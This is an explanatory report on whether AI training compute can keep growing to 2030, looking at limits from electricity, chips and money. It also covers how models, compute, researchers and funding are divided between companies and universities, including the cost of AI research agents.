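Their share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80 percent within five years, and reaches 100 percent after 5.6 years. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the total.

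OpenAI and Anthropic would probably run out of available compute sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic could obtain at most half of the total, they would reach that limit in a little over three years, or in two years if the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year.

The compute used for a single training run can also grow faster than its developer's total compute for a while. AI power demand is split roughly equally among training, experiments and running finished models, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Devoting all compute to training would roughly triple training compute, but only once, and would leave no capacity to serve paying customers.

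Once these companies can no longer grow faster than the industry as a whole, fourfold growth will require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers growth like this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Its starting point of $1 trillion for 2027 already looks low compared with TrendForce's forecast, so the size of the economy could limit spending sooner.

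### What could be built by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030 if someone were willing to pay for it. The table gives its estimates for each limit.

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
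| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects the time each batch of data takes to pass through the network and back. Larger batches speed up training only up to a point, so a training run of fixed length has a maximum size.

A shortage of data could limit growth earlier. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times as much as the largest known training sets. If parameters grow in proportion to data, training on 30 times as much text would use 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger training runs would need images, video, audio or model-generated text.

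Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 435 times the compute used for Grok 3, was likely to be feasible, with power the first limit and chips the second. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 3's release in early 2025, developers would reach that scale in late 2028. Threefold growth would delay this only until the second half of 2030, so the forecast allows for a considerable slowdown.

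Its assumption about chip supply has proved conservative. A training run of this size needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, the world total would have to be about 100 million. Buyers had acquired about 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

Epoch AI overestimated how much of this compute would go into one run. It expected developers to use about 80 percent of their compute for training, but its later work found that they used roughly one-third. OpenAI's share of the world's compute, at 10 to 15 percent, was also at the low end of the 10 to 40 percent that Epoch AI had assumed. If a developer had 12.5 percent of the world's compute and put a third of that into one run, the world total would need to be about 480 million H100-equivalents. Sales growing 2.5-fold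 a year would still reach that total in 2029, but spending that year would have to be nearly $5 trillion, even with chips improving 49 percent a year. The spending needed would be lower if developers took a larger share of the world's chips or used more of their own for training.

### Electricity and local opposition

An H100 chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of them, which required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later work with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Longterm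 Wiki. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection, that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

Developers can afford the electricity, but getting it delivered in time is difficult. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that even power from new gas plants with carbon capture would add only about 20 percent to the cost of H100s, or 40 percent to the cost of chips in 2030.

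The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation roughly twice as long. In several major markets, the announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak. The IEA also used satellites to track 93 large AI data centres under construction, which will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at peak demand.

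These figures suggest that Epoch AI underestimated the amount of power that companies would try to obtain. In 2024 it expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA now expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity worldwide by then, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. If the United States gets half of that AI capacity, it will add at least 45 gigawatts.

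It is less clear how much computing the electricity will support. In April, the IEA projected that electricity use at AI data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 percent a year. If chips became 28 percent more efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, AI compute could grow only 1.6-fold a year. But in 2025, electricity use at these data centres rose 50 percent while the world's AI compute tripled, so each unit of electricity supported about twice as much computing power. If that doubling continued each year, compute could grow 2.5-fold a year. The 2025 comparison is rough because it compares a whole year's electricity use with the stock of chips at year-end.

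Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that gas plants could be built in under two years. Since then, orders for gas turbines have risen 70 percent in a single year, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. A site without a grid connection also needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, which would supplement the grid but not replace it.

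Residents increasingly oppose data centres because of electricity prices and environmental damage, and planning authorities are struggling with the number of applications. A large new data centre can lower everyone's bills if the region has spare generating capacity, because it spreads fixed costs over more sales, but it can raise them if supply is tight. Two utilities also objected when Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. They tried to limit the deal to 300 megawatts, arguing that it avoided shared grid costs. Companies can respond to local opposition by building elsewhere, so it is more likely to delay particular projects than to set a firm limit on how much they build.

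### Chips, memory and construction time

Besides the processor itself, chip factories face bottlenecks in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in late 2023 to about 35,000 a year later, then by 60 percent a year through 2026. Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow 30 to 100 percent a year.

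Computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. Memory is the tighter constraint for now. In April, the IEA expected the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, so some of the extra money in 2027 budgets will probably pay for higher prices instead of more chips.

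Construction time makes this harder to plan. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. At the recent pace, training compute grows 29-fold in that time. A developer that wants to keep up with that pace therefore has to commit to buildings and power for far larger runs before it knows whether today's models will earn enough to justify the investment. It can reduce the risk by spreading a run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra, or by renting. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, already has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

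### The longest useful training run

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but waiting has a cost. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but on older chips, with older methods and perhaps a smaller budget. If these advantages together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves a result proportional to:

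L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, hardware budgets 2.5-fold and the efficiency of methods threefold, g is about 2.4 and the best length is five months. The best length rises to eight months if budgets stop growing, and to two and a half years if methods also stop improving. Slower growth in spending would make longer runs worthwhile, which would offset part of the loss.

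The formula gives a rough upper limit, because new chips arrive in jumps and developers can use their old ones for something else after a run. Developers also lose customers if they release a model late. Epoch AI assumed that runs in 2030 would last two to nine months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, and outsiders have guessed that GPT-4 took about 100 days.

Extending a run from 100 days to nine months gives 2.7 times the compute. Training time at the frontier has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year, so developers would use up this gain in a little over two years. After that, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.3-fold a year unless they bought chips faster.

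### Whether demand will pay for it

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue to the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Companies depend more on investors as spending grows. Capital spending now takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and the IEA says data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. They need to borrow or raise money from investors, whose sentiment can change much faster than companies can build power lines.

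To recover a $1 trillion investment over five years with a 10 percent return, owners would need about $264 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. Buildings last longer than five years, which lowers the required amount, but each new year of investment raises it. Some of the income will come from advertising and ordinary cloud services rather than from selling AI models.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that customers will pay. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, to $30 billion, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Spending on compute, its largest cost, was set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. That is $24 billion a year, so revenue was nearly twice as high and growing faster. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. EconoTimes'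 *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the world's data-centre spending to double within two years from its 2026 level of $1 trillion.

But a forecast of more spending is weak evidence that the spending will pay off. The IEA also forecasts much less spending than Bank of America. According to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), the IEA expects data-centre electricity demand to double by 2030 on $4 trillion of spending. On Bank of America's path, spending would reach about $4.5 trillion by the end of 2028. If the IEA's total covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, less than Bank of America's figure for 2026 alone. Budgets would then be flat or falling for the rest of the decade, and a hundredfold increase in training compute would take closer to 11.5 years than three. The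 two forecasts may define the spending differently, however.

People who argue that companies have overbuilt also point to the servers that were unsold in late November and to that month's slow growth in spending on AI models. And chips, unlike railways or fibre-optic cables, lose value quickly while their owners wait for demand. If price-performance rises 49 percent a year, a chip should lose a third of its value each year and 70 percent within three years, so an owner whose customers arrive three years late would lose most of the investment.

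Prices in 2026 do not yet show that kind of loss. A one-year rental contract for an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more in April 2026 than a year earlier, so owners who bought early were still finding customers.

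## How computing power, people and money are divided

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. But universities published about two-thirds of the AI papers of 2024, almost six times as many as companies. Companies are also well ahead in computing power, new PhDs and research money, though how far ahead depends on what one counts.

### Notable models

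Both sets of figures come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI.

| Who built the model | Notable models, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities | 1 | 1.1% |
| Others | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models. Tsinghua University in Beijing worked on four. Universities alone account for only one model in the table, so at least three of Tsinghua's four involved a partner outside academia.

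Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, whose researchers choose the models by hand. A model can qualify if it improved on the best known result, has historical significance or is widely cited. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. The criteria probably favour companies, because beating the best known result in language or image generation usually takes a lot of compute. The many small models that university groups train for a single experiment rarely meet any of the criteria. Citations would suit universities better, but they take time to accumulate, and Stanford HAI used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, when a model from December had been out for about two months.

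Epoch AI's database has also included models because they were widely used or deployed in a prominent setting. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) leaves out models that qualified only on those grounds, because companies can reach many customers and universities usually can't. Its examples of company models in this group include Stable Diffusion, which generates images, and AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes.

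A different definition could move the companies' share by several points, but they would still dominate. If the list had included ten university models instead of one, the companies' share would have been 84 percent. The totals are also uncertain, since the full chapter lists 50 notable models for the United States in 2025 and the Stanford HAI web summary of it lists 59.

### Who owns the computers

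Counting models gives a small model the same weight as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured computing power instead, using a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from more than half to about a fifth.

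Public machines still gained computing power over those six years, even as their share of the total fell from 60 to 20 percent. Their computing power would have shrunk only if the total had grown less than threefold, and the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 alone.

The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Public laboratories usually announce their supercomputers, while companies can keep theirs secret, so companies' true share may be higher. The 20 percent is also based on who owns the machines, which makes it a poor estimate of how much computing power university researchers use. Universities rent chips from company clouds, and government machines run weather models and weapons simulations as well as academic AI research.

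Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware reported in papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Teams with at least one company author used hardware whose top speed was, on average, five times that of other teams' hardware. About 30 percent of the teams with company authors had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

Many company researchers had about as much hardware as academics, but some had far more, which raised the average. The comparison also leaves out how long each team ran its chips. A university group can do the same calculation as a company team with hardware five times as fast, but it takes a month instead of six days, so the group can try fewer ideas in a year.

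### How universities lost the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues tracked the change over several decades using data on more than 650 models. They called a model large-scale if its training compute put it in the top quarter of models from the same period. This threshold rises as the field grows, since a fixed one would have excluded nearly every early model.

Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent by the early 2020s. Company-only teams have dominated since 2017, building about 81 percent of large-scale models in 2022. Joint academic and company teams have accounted for about 20 percent since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these collaborations may have contributed to company dominance, because some academics used them to move into industry.

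An earlier article in *Science*, *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, found an even larger shift, with companies' share of the biggest AI models rising from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The findings probably differ partly because the top quarter of all models includes many that are well below the frontier, where a university can still compete.

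The gap was widest for models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled text or images. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Although the team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, they used less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the largest company model.

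Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues point to government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which give researchers exceptional amounts of money and compute. The compute divide may therefore be smaller in China.

Money is only one of the four causes they propose. Running thousands of chips together also takes specialist engineers, and PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams. Many leading company laboratories belong to cloud providers or have partnerships with them, so they get computing free or at a discount. The fourth cause is that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. To the extent that this explains the gap, universities chose other work rather than being unable to afford the computing, and cheaper chips would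 not change that choice.

### What universities study instead

Besiroglu and colleagues searched about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning to find out whether academics were leaving subjects that need a lot of compute. They estimated how much compute a subfield needed from how often abstracts used words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in the frequency of these words was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. The fall was steeper in language modelling, at 2.76 percent. Use of the words grew by 33 percent in company abstracts, compared with 17.8 percent in academic ones.

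This is weaker evidence than the counts of models, because an author can mention scale without using much hardware. The word list also contains "GPT", "Megatron" and "175b", which refer to particular company models or their sizes, so it partly measures interest in what companies had built. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the overall pattern survived reasonable changes to the list. It is still unclear whether rising compute needs drove academics out of a subject, or whether companies moved into subjects they could make money from and used their own chips there.

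Many academics still studied language models, using ones that companies had released, above all BERT, which Google published in 2018. The number of papers on BERT or its close relatives at the NeurIPS conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers. This reliance on released models gives companies some influence over what outsiders study. Besiroglu and colleagues expected a popular model to set standards for design and data formats, and to draw researchers towards the topics it made easy to study.

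### The worry about scrutiny

Besiroglu and colleagues worried most about who would check the systems. They argued that companies have some reason to look for faults, since a more reliable model is worth more, but the usual commercial pressure to do so is weak. Customers can't easily judge the risks of an AI system, and regulators have trouble writing rules for it. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society rather than on the company responsible. And a company that stops to test may lose the market to one that doesn't.

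Academics are better placed in some respects, because they don't depend on the product for their income and they build careers by publishing, including about failures. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a well-known critical paper from 2021 on the risks of large language models. Google reportedly dismissed one of its employees after they co-wrote it. A tenured professor would have been much less likely to be dismissed. Companies, however, can observe how a system behaves with millions of users, which no university can do.

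They also tested whether companies share less of their work. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 presented a new model, and 69 of those came with published code. After adjusting for the year and number of authors, they estimated that a paper written entirely by company researchers was 32 percentage points less likely to come with code than one written entirely by academics. Since about 81 percent of purely academic teams released their code, the estimate for a purely corporate team is about 49 percent.

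That estimate comes from only 94 papers, and its reported standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 62 percentage points. The sample supports the claim that companies shared less code, but it is too small to show precisely how much less.

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most compute-intensive models.

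Using a model has become easier, however. In 2025, developers sold access to 45 of the 95 notable models through a programming interface, which was the most common form of release. The next most common was to publish the parameters with no restrictions on their use. Outsiders can therefore test the answers of many leading models, though they cannot reproduce how any of those models were made. The worry of 2024 has largely come true for research into how models are trained, but less so for research into how they behave.

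Companies' share of models has probably risen further since 2022, but the two studies don't show by how much because they count different sets of models. The 91.6 percent figure covers all notable models, while the 81 percent figure covers only the quarter that used the most computing power and excludes models listed only because they were widely used. Companies' share is highest among the largest models, so their share of the top quarter in 2025 may well have been above 91.6 percent.

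Smaller models are a partial exception. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection of training data. But OLMo 3 scored 78 percent on a 2025 mathematics contest, while every other model in Stanford HAI's comparison scored above 91 percent.

### Papers and citations

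The number of AI papers more than doubled between 2013 and 2024, from about 102,000 to 258,000 a year. Where Stanford HAI could identify the authors' employers, universities accounted for 68.1 percent of the 2024 total, government institutions for 12.4 percent and companies for 11.5 percent. The company share was about a quarter in the United States and 18 percent in China, where government institutions accounted for 25 percent.

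These figures cover English-language publications of every quality, in journals, conferences and online repositories. Companies appear much more important at the leading conferences, where Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 38 percent of papers had at least one company author in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. Their count includes papers written jointly with academics, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above.

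Universities produced more of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers than any other group from 2021 to 2024. Companies produced 19 of the top 100 papers from 2022, but six of those from 2024.

But the six cannot include every paper with a company author, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to five. Stanford HAI counts papers written jointly by companies and universities in a separate category. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have occurred because companies now publish their most influential research with academic partners. The 2024 list could also change as citations accumulate.

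Another explanation, more troubling for universities, is that companies may have stopped publishing their best work. Company papers became rarer in the top 100 while companies' share of notable models kept growing, as one would expect if they were keeping results secret. In that case, universities' share of influential papers would have grown because companies were withholding knowledge from the public, not because universities knew more. The citation counts are consistent with both explanations.

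### Where researchers go

Companies now hire most people who finish a PhD in AI. In 2004, only 21 percent took jobs in industry, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. The 2024 AI Index, which used a survey of American and Canadian departments, put the share at about 41 percent in 2011, almost the same as the share who went to universities. By 2022, about 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to universities.

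Academia doesn't necessarily shrink when only a small share of PhD graduates stay. A professor may train ten or twenty PhD students over a career, and one of them is enough to fill the post when the professor retires. Universities lose more when established researchers leave, because they take their experience, grants and ability to train others with them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' hiring of AI faculty has risen eightfold since 2006. The fivefold pay gap among the top earners is an obvious reason.

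Immigration no longer replaces these losses as easily in the United States. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. These figures combine universities and companies, so they don't show which has lost more. The smaller pool of candidates is likely to be harder on universities that can't match company salaries.

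Some academics have turned down company jobs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and co-author Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for what the two call the "Silicon Tower". They argue that AI laboratories have models months ahead of anything the public can use, and that people who work with those models become more productive and more powerful. If professors and students keep moving to the laboratories, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the laboratories build.

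The hiring figures support the claim that expertise is moving from universities to companies, but the conclusion that academics should stay is harder to defend on the same premises. If only company employees see the most advanced systems, an academic who declines a job there stays independent but falls behind on the knowledge that made their independence valuable. Staying helps most in subjects where researchers can learn enough from public models, such as the effect of AI on jobs or the law, and least for questions about systems that companies have not released.

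### Research budgets

Most comparisons of public and private AI funding combine research with other spending. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that non-defence US government agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, and that the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. They compare this with the more than $340 billion that companies worldwide spent on AI that year. That total is far too large to be mainly research. The largest technology companies' investment plans for 2026 also combine research with other spending, since much of the money will pay for data centres that serve customers.

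Epoch AI splits OpenAI's computing bill for 2024 into about $1.8 billion for running its models for users and about $5 billion for research and training. Microsoft presumably paid separately to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so the full cost of serving users was higher, but that doesn't change the research figure.

OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, more than three times what American civilian agencies allocated to AI in 2021. Public budgets will have changed in those three years, but the comparison also understates the gap in computing, because grants have to cover salaries, students and overheads as well, while OpenAI's $5 billion was for computing alone.

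Public research has more money than these two figures show. The American figure leaves out defence research, universities' own funds and donations. In Europe, national governments, not the Commission, pay for most public research. Yet company budgets are growing much faster. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training and experiments take about two-thirds of the power used for AI in general. If OpenAI's compute spending divides the same way, about $33 billion of it will go to training and experiments that year. That is 22 times the 2021 allocation of American civilian agencies.

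Much of that money pays for large training runs that universities aren't trying to do. The cost of equipping one researcher is a better test of whether academics can keep up in ordinary research.

### The cost of AI agents

That cost has risen quickly in 2026 because researchers have begun handing much of their daily work to AI agents, which write code, look for faults and monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gave the first detailed figures. In January, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median had risen to more than $600 of AI use a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title put the median at $2,400.

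The heaviest users cost far more. In August, one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, and by November top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The table shows what these amounts would total over a year of 250 working days.

| OpenAI researchers | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August 2026 | $600 | $150,000 |
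| Median, November report | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August 2026 | $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| Top researchers, November report | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

The median quadrupled in at most three months, so it doubled at least every six weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a slightly faster recent pace. That pace can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

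A typical grant is much smaller by comparison. In the early 2020s, the US National Science Foundation's small grants in computer science paid at most $600,000 over up to three years. The median OpenAI researcher would use AI worth that much in a year, and the grant also has to pay for students, part of a professor's salary and the university's overheads. Setting aside a tenth of the grant for agents would give a group $20,000 a year, enough for about eight days at the OpenAI median. A European Research Council starting grant is larger, normally up to €1.5 million over five years, but that €300,000 a year has to support a whole team.

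OpenAI's own cost is lower than these figures because they include its profit margin. If half of the list price were margin, $2,400 of use would cost OpenAI $1,200, while a university without a discount would pay the full $2,400. However, when OpenAI's staff use agents, they take up chips that could otherwise be serving customers or training models.

The figures may also overstate how much a university would need to spend to do comparable work. People who don't see a bill for what they use have little reason to economise. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build its computing infrastructure. Two of the uses that grew most were technical help and monitoring runs, and a university group with eight chips has much less infrastructure to look after.

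The amount of research that a dollar of agent use buys also varies. OpenAI calculated that by August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, but this measures how long they ran, not how much they achieved. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By the autumn, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

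Even with those discounts, the difference is hard to dismiss. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster, and that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since January 2025. It also says its available compute grew a lot, so agents account for only part of these gains. If agents do make researchers more productive, academics who can't afford them will fall behind even on small experiments, where they had been able to compete.

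There is little public evidence on how universities pay for agents. In the largest known arrangement, OpenAI said in July that it would give 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*). The same week, OpenAI described how it had cut the number of tokens its agents use, which lowers the cost of offers like this one.

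The gift can't cover as much use per person as OpenAI's own staff have. If 100,000 academics each used $2,400 a day, the annual total would be $60 billion at list prices, more than the company planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. Even at August's median of $600, it would be $15 billion. Most recipients will therefore use much less, either by choice or because OpenAI limits them. Those who come to rely on free access will need other funding if it ends after 2027. Until then, the researchers best placed to check OpenAI's claims may be working with tools that OpenAI can withdraw.

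## Whether cheaper computing narrows the gap for universities

Cheaper computing does not by itself narrow the gap in computing power between universities and companies. When both pay the same price, a price cut increases the computing each can buy by the same percentage. Lower prices do shorten the time before a university can afford to repeat what a company has done. The wait is years if the university trains the model itself, but often only months if it can download one of similar ability.

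### Why the price cancels out

Since a buyer's compute is its budget times the operations each dollar buys, dividing a company's compute by a university's removes the price:

company compute ÷ university compute = company budget ÷ university budget

A company that spends $100 million has 1,000 times the compute of a research group that spends $100,000. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, both can buy ten times as much compute, and the company still has 1,000 times as much as the group. Suppose the company's budget then grows 3.4-fold a year, the recent pace for frontier training runs, while the group's stays the same. After three years, the company would have about 39,000 times as much compute as the group.

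Universities often pay more for the same computing than large companies do, so the ratio of what companies can buy to what universities can buy is larger than the ratio of their budgets. A general fall in prices does not change this ratio as long as the companies' percentage discount stays the same.

Cheaper computing could widen the gap, because companies can respond by spending more. If they bought 2 percent more computing for every 1 percent fall in price, their compute would rise 2.2-fold in a year, compared with 1.49-fold for a university with a fixed grant. If they bought only 0.5 percent more, their compute would rise 1.2-fold and the university would narrow the gap. Company budgets have grown while chips got cheaper, but revenue and investors' enthusiasm have grown too, so it is hard to tell how much of the budget growth was a response to price.

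### How long a fixed budget has to wait

A group with a fixed budget can eventually afford a training run that only a large company could once pay for. The wait depends on how far the cost has to fall and how fast chips and methods improve:

years of waiting = ln(original cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain from chips × yearly gain from methods)

If the price-performance of chips rises 1.49-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the cost of reaching a given result falls 4.47-fold a year. At that rate, a result that cost $100 million would cost $100,000 after 4.6 years. The table keeps the annual gain from chips at 1.49-fold and varies the gain from methods.

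| Yearly gain from methods | Years to a 100-fold reduction | Years to a 1,000-fold reduction | Years to a 10,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 17.3 | 23.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Twofold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Threefold | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Fivefold | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Better methods reduce costs much more than cheaper chips do. With both improving, a thousandfold cost reduction would take 4.6 years. It would take 6.3 years if only methods kept improving, at threefold a year, and 17.3 years if only chips kept getting cheaper.

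The threefold figure is also the less certain of the two. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues derived it from the cost of running models, but a university repeating a training run needs the figure for training. Ho and colleagues estimate that figure at about 2.7-fold a year, which implies a five-year wait. For very small models, a decade of better methods may have produced a total saving of only about 20-fold, and at that rate a thousandfold reduction would take almost ten years.

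Karpathy's repeat of GPT-2 showed its cost falling about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the wait would be longer, about seven and a half years. He compared the two models by a combined score on 22 tests, Willison reports, and many of the improvements he used came from modded-nanogpt, a public code repository. Recent frontier models rely partly on secret methods, so outsiders may have to wait even longer to repeat them.

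The wait also gets longer with each generation. If frontier budgets grow 3.4-fold a year, the wait for next year's leading model will be about ten months longer than the wait for this year's. Over a decade, a group with a fixed budget would work through only about five and a half years' worth of leading models.

### The case for convergence

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that the growing gap in compute will eventually stop mattering very much. They compare the leading developer with a "meek" one that never has more than $1,000 for a training run. The two start with the same budget, and both get chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The leading developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Each developer's loss follows a version of the Chinchilla formula:

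L = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155

C is the compute in FLOP, with better methods counted as extra compute, and 1.7 is the minimum loss. At the starting price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, both begin about 0.85 above that minimum. The table shows the formula's results from that starting point.

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leading developer's spending, relative to the other's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
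| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leading developer's spending reaches almost $200 billion by year 15. By then its model has almost no loss left to remove, while the small model is still improving. Falling prices don't change the ratio of compute, but they eventually narrow this gap because the same proportional increase in compute comes to help the small model more than the large one.

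Convergence therefore depends on chips and methods continuing to improve for everyone. If methods had stopped improving at the start, the formula would put the peak after about eight years, at 0.44, more than twice as high. The timing also depends on the scaling law. With the flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues found, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

Running a model should become affordable sooner than training one. Developers increase parameters and data together, so a user who can afford to run a model ten times as large gets one that took about 100 times as much compute to train. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective size of the model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year, until the user can run the best model available.

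The prediction for training looks too optimistic so far. It was based on an estimate that $1,000 was enough to train a leading model in 2017, and it implied that by early 2026 a $1,000 model would be within about 0.1 of the best model's loss. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model with roughly the abilities of GPT-2 for $73. Spending $1,000 would have produced a better model, but hardly one that could compete with that year's leading models.

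A small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which makes up only a small part of ordinary text. A model that learns the rules barely lowers its average loss, but it can do sums that another model can't. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. The observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak. After ten years it would need about 30, which is still only a couple of sentences, so the models would not be interchangeable.

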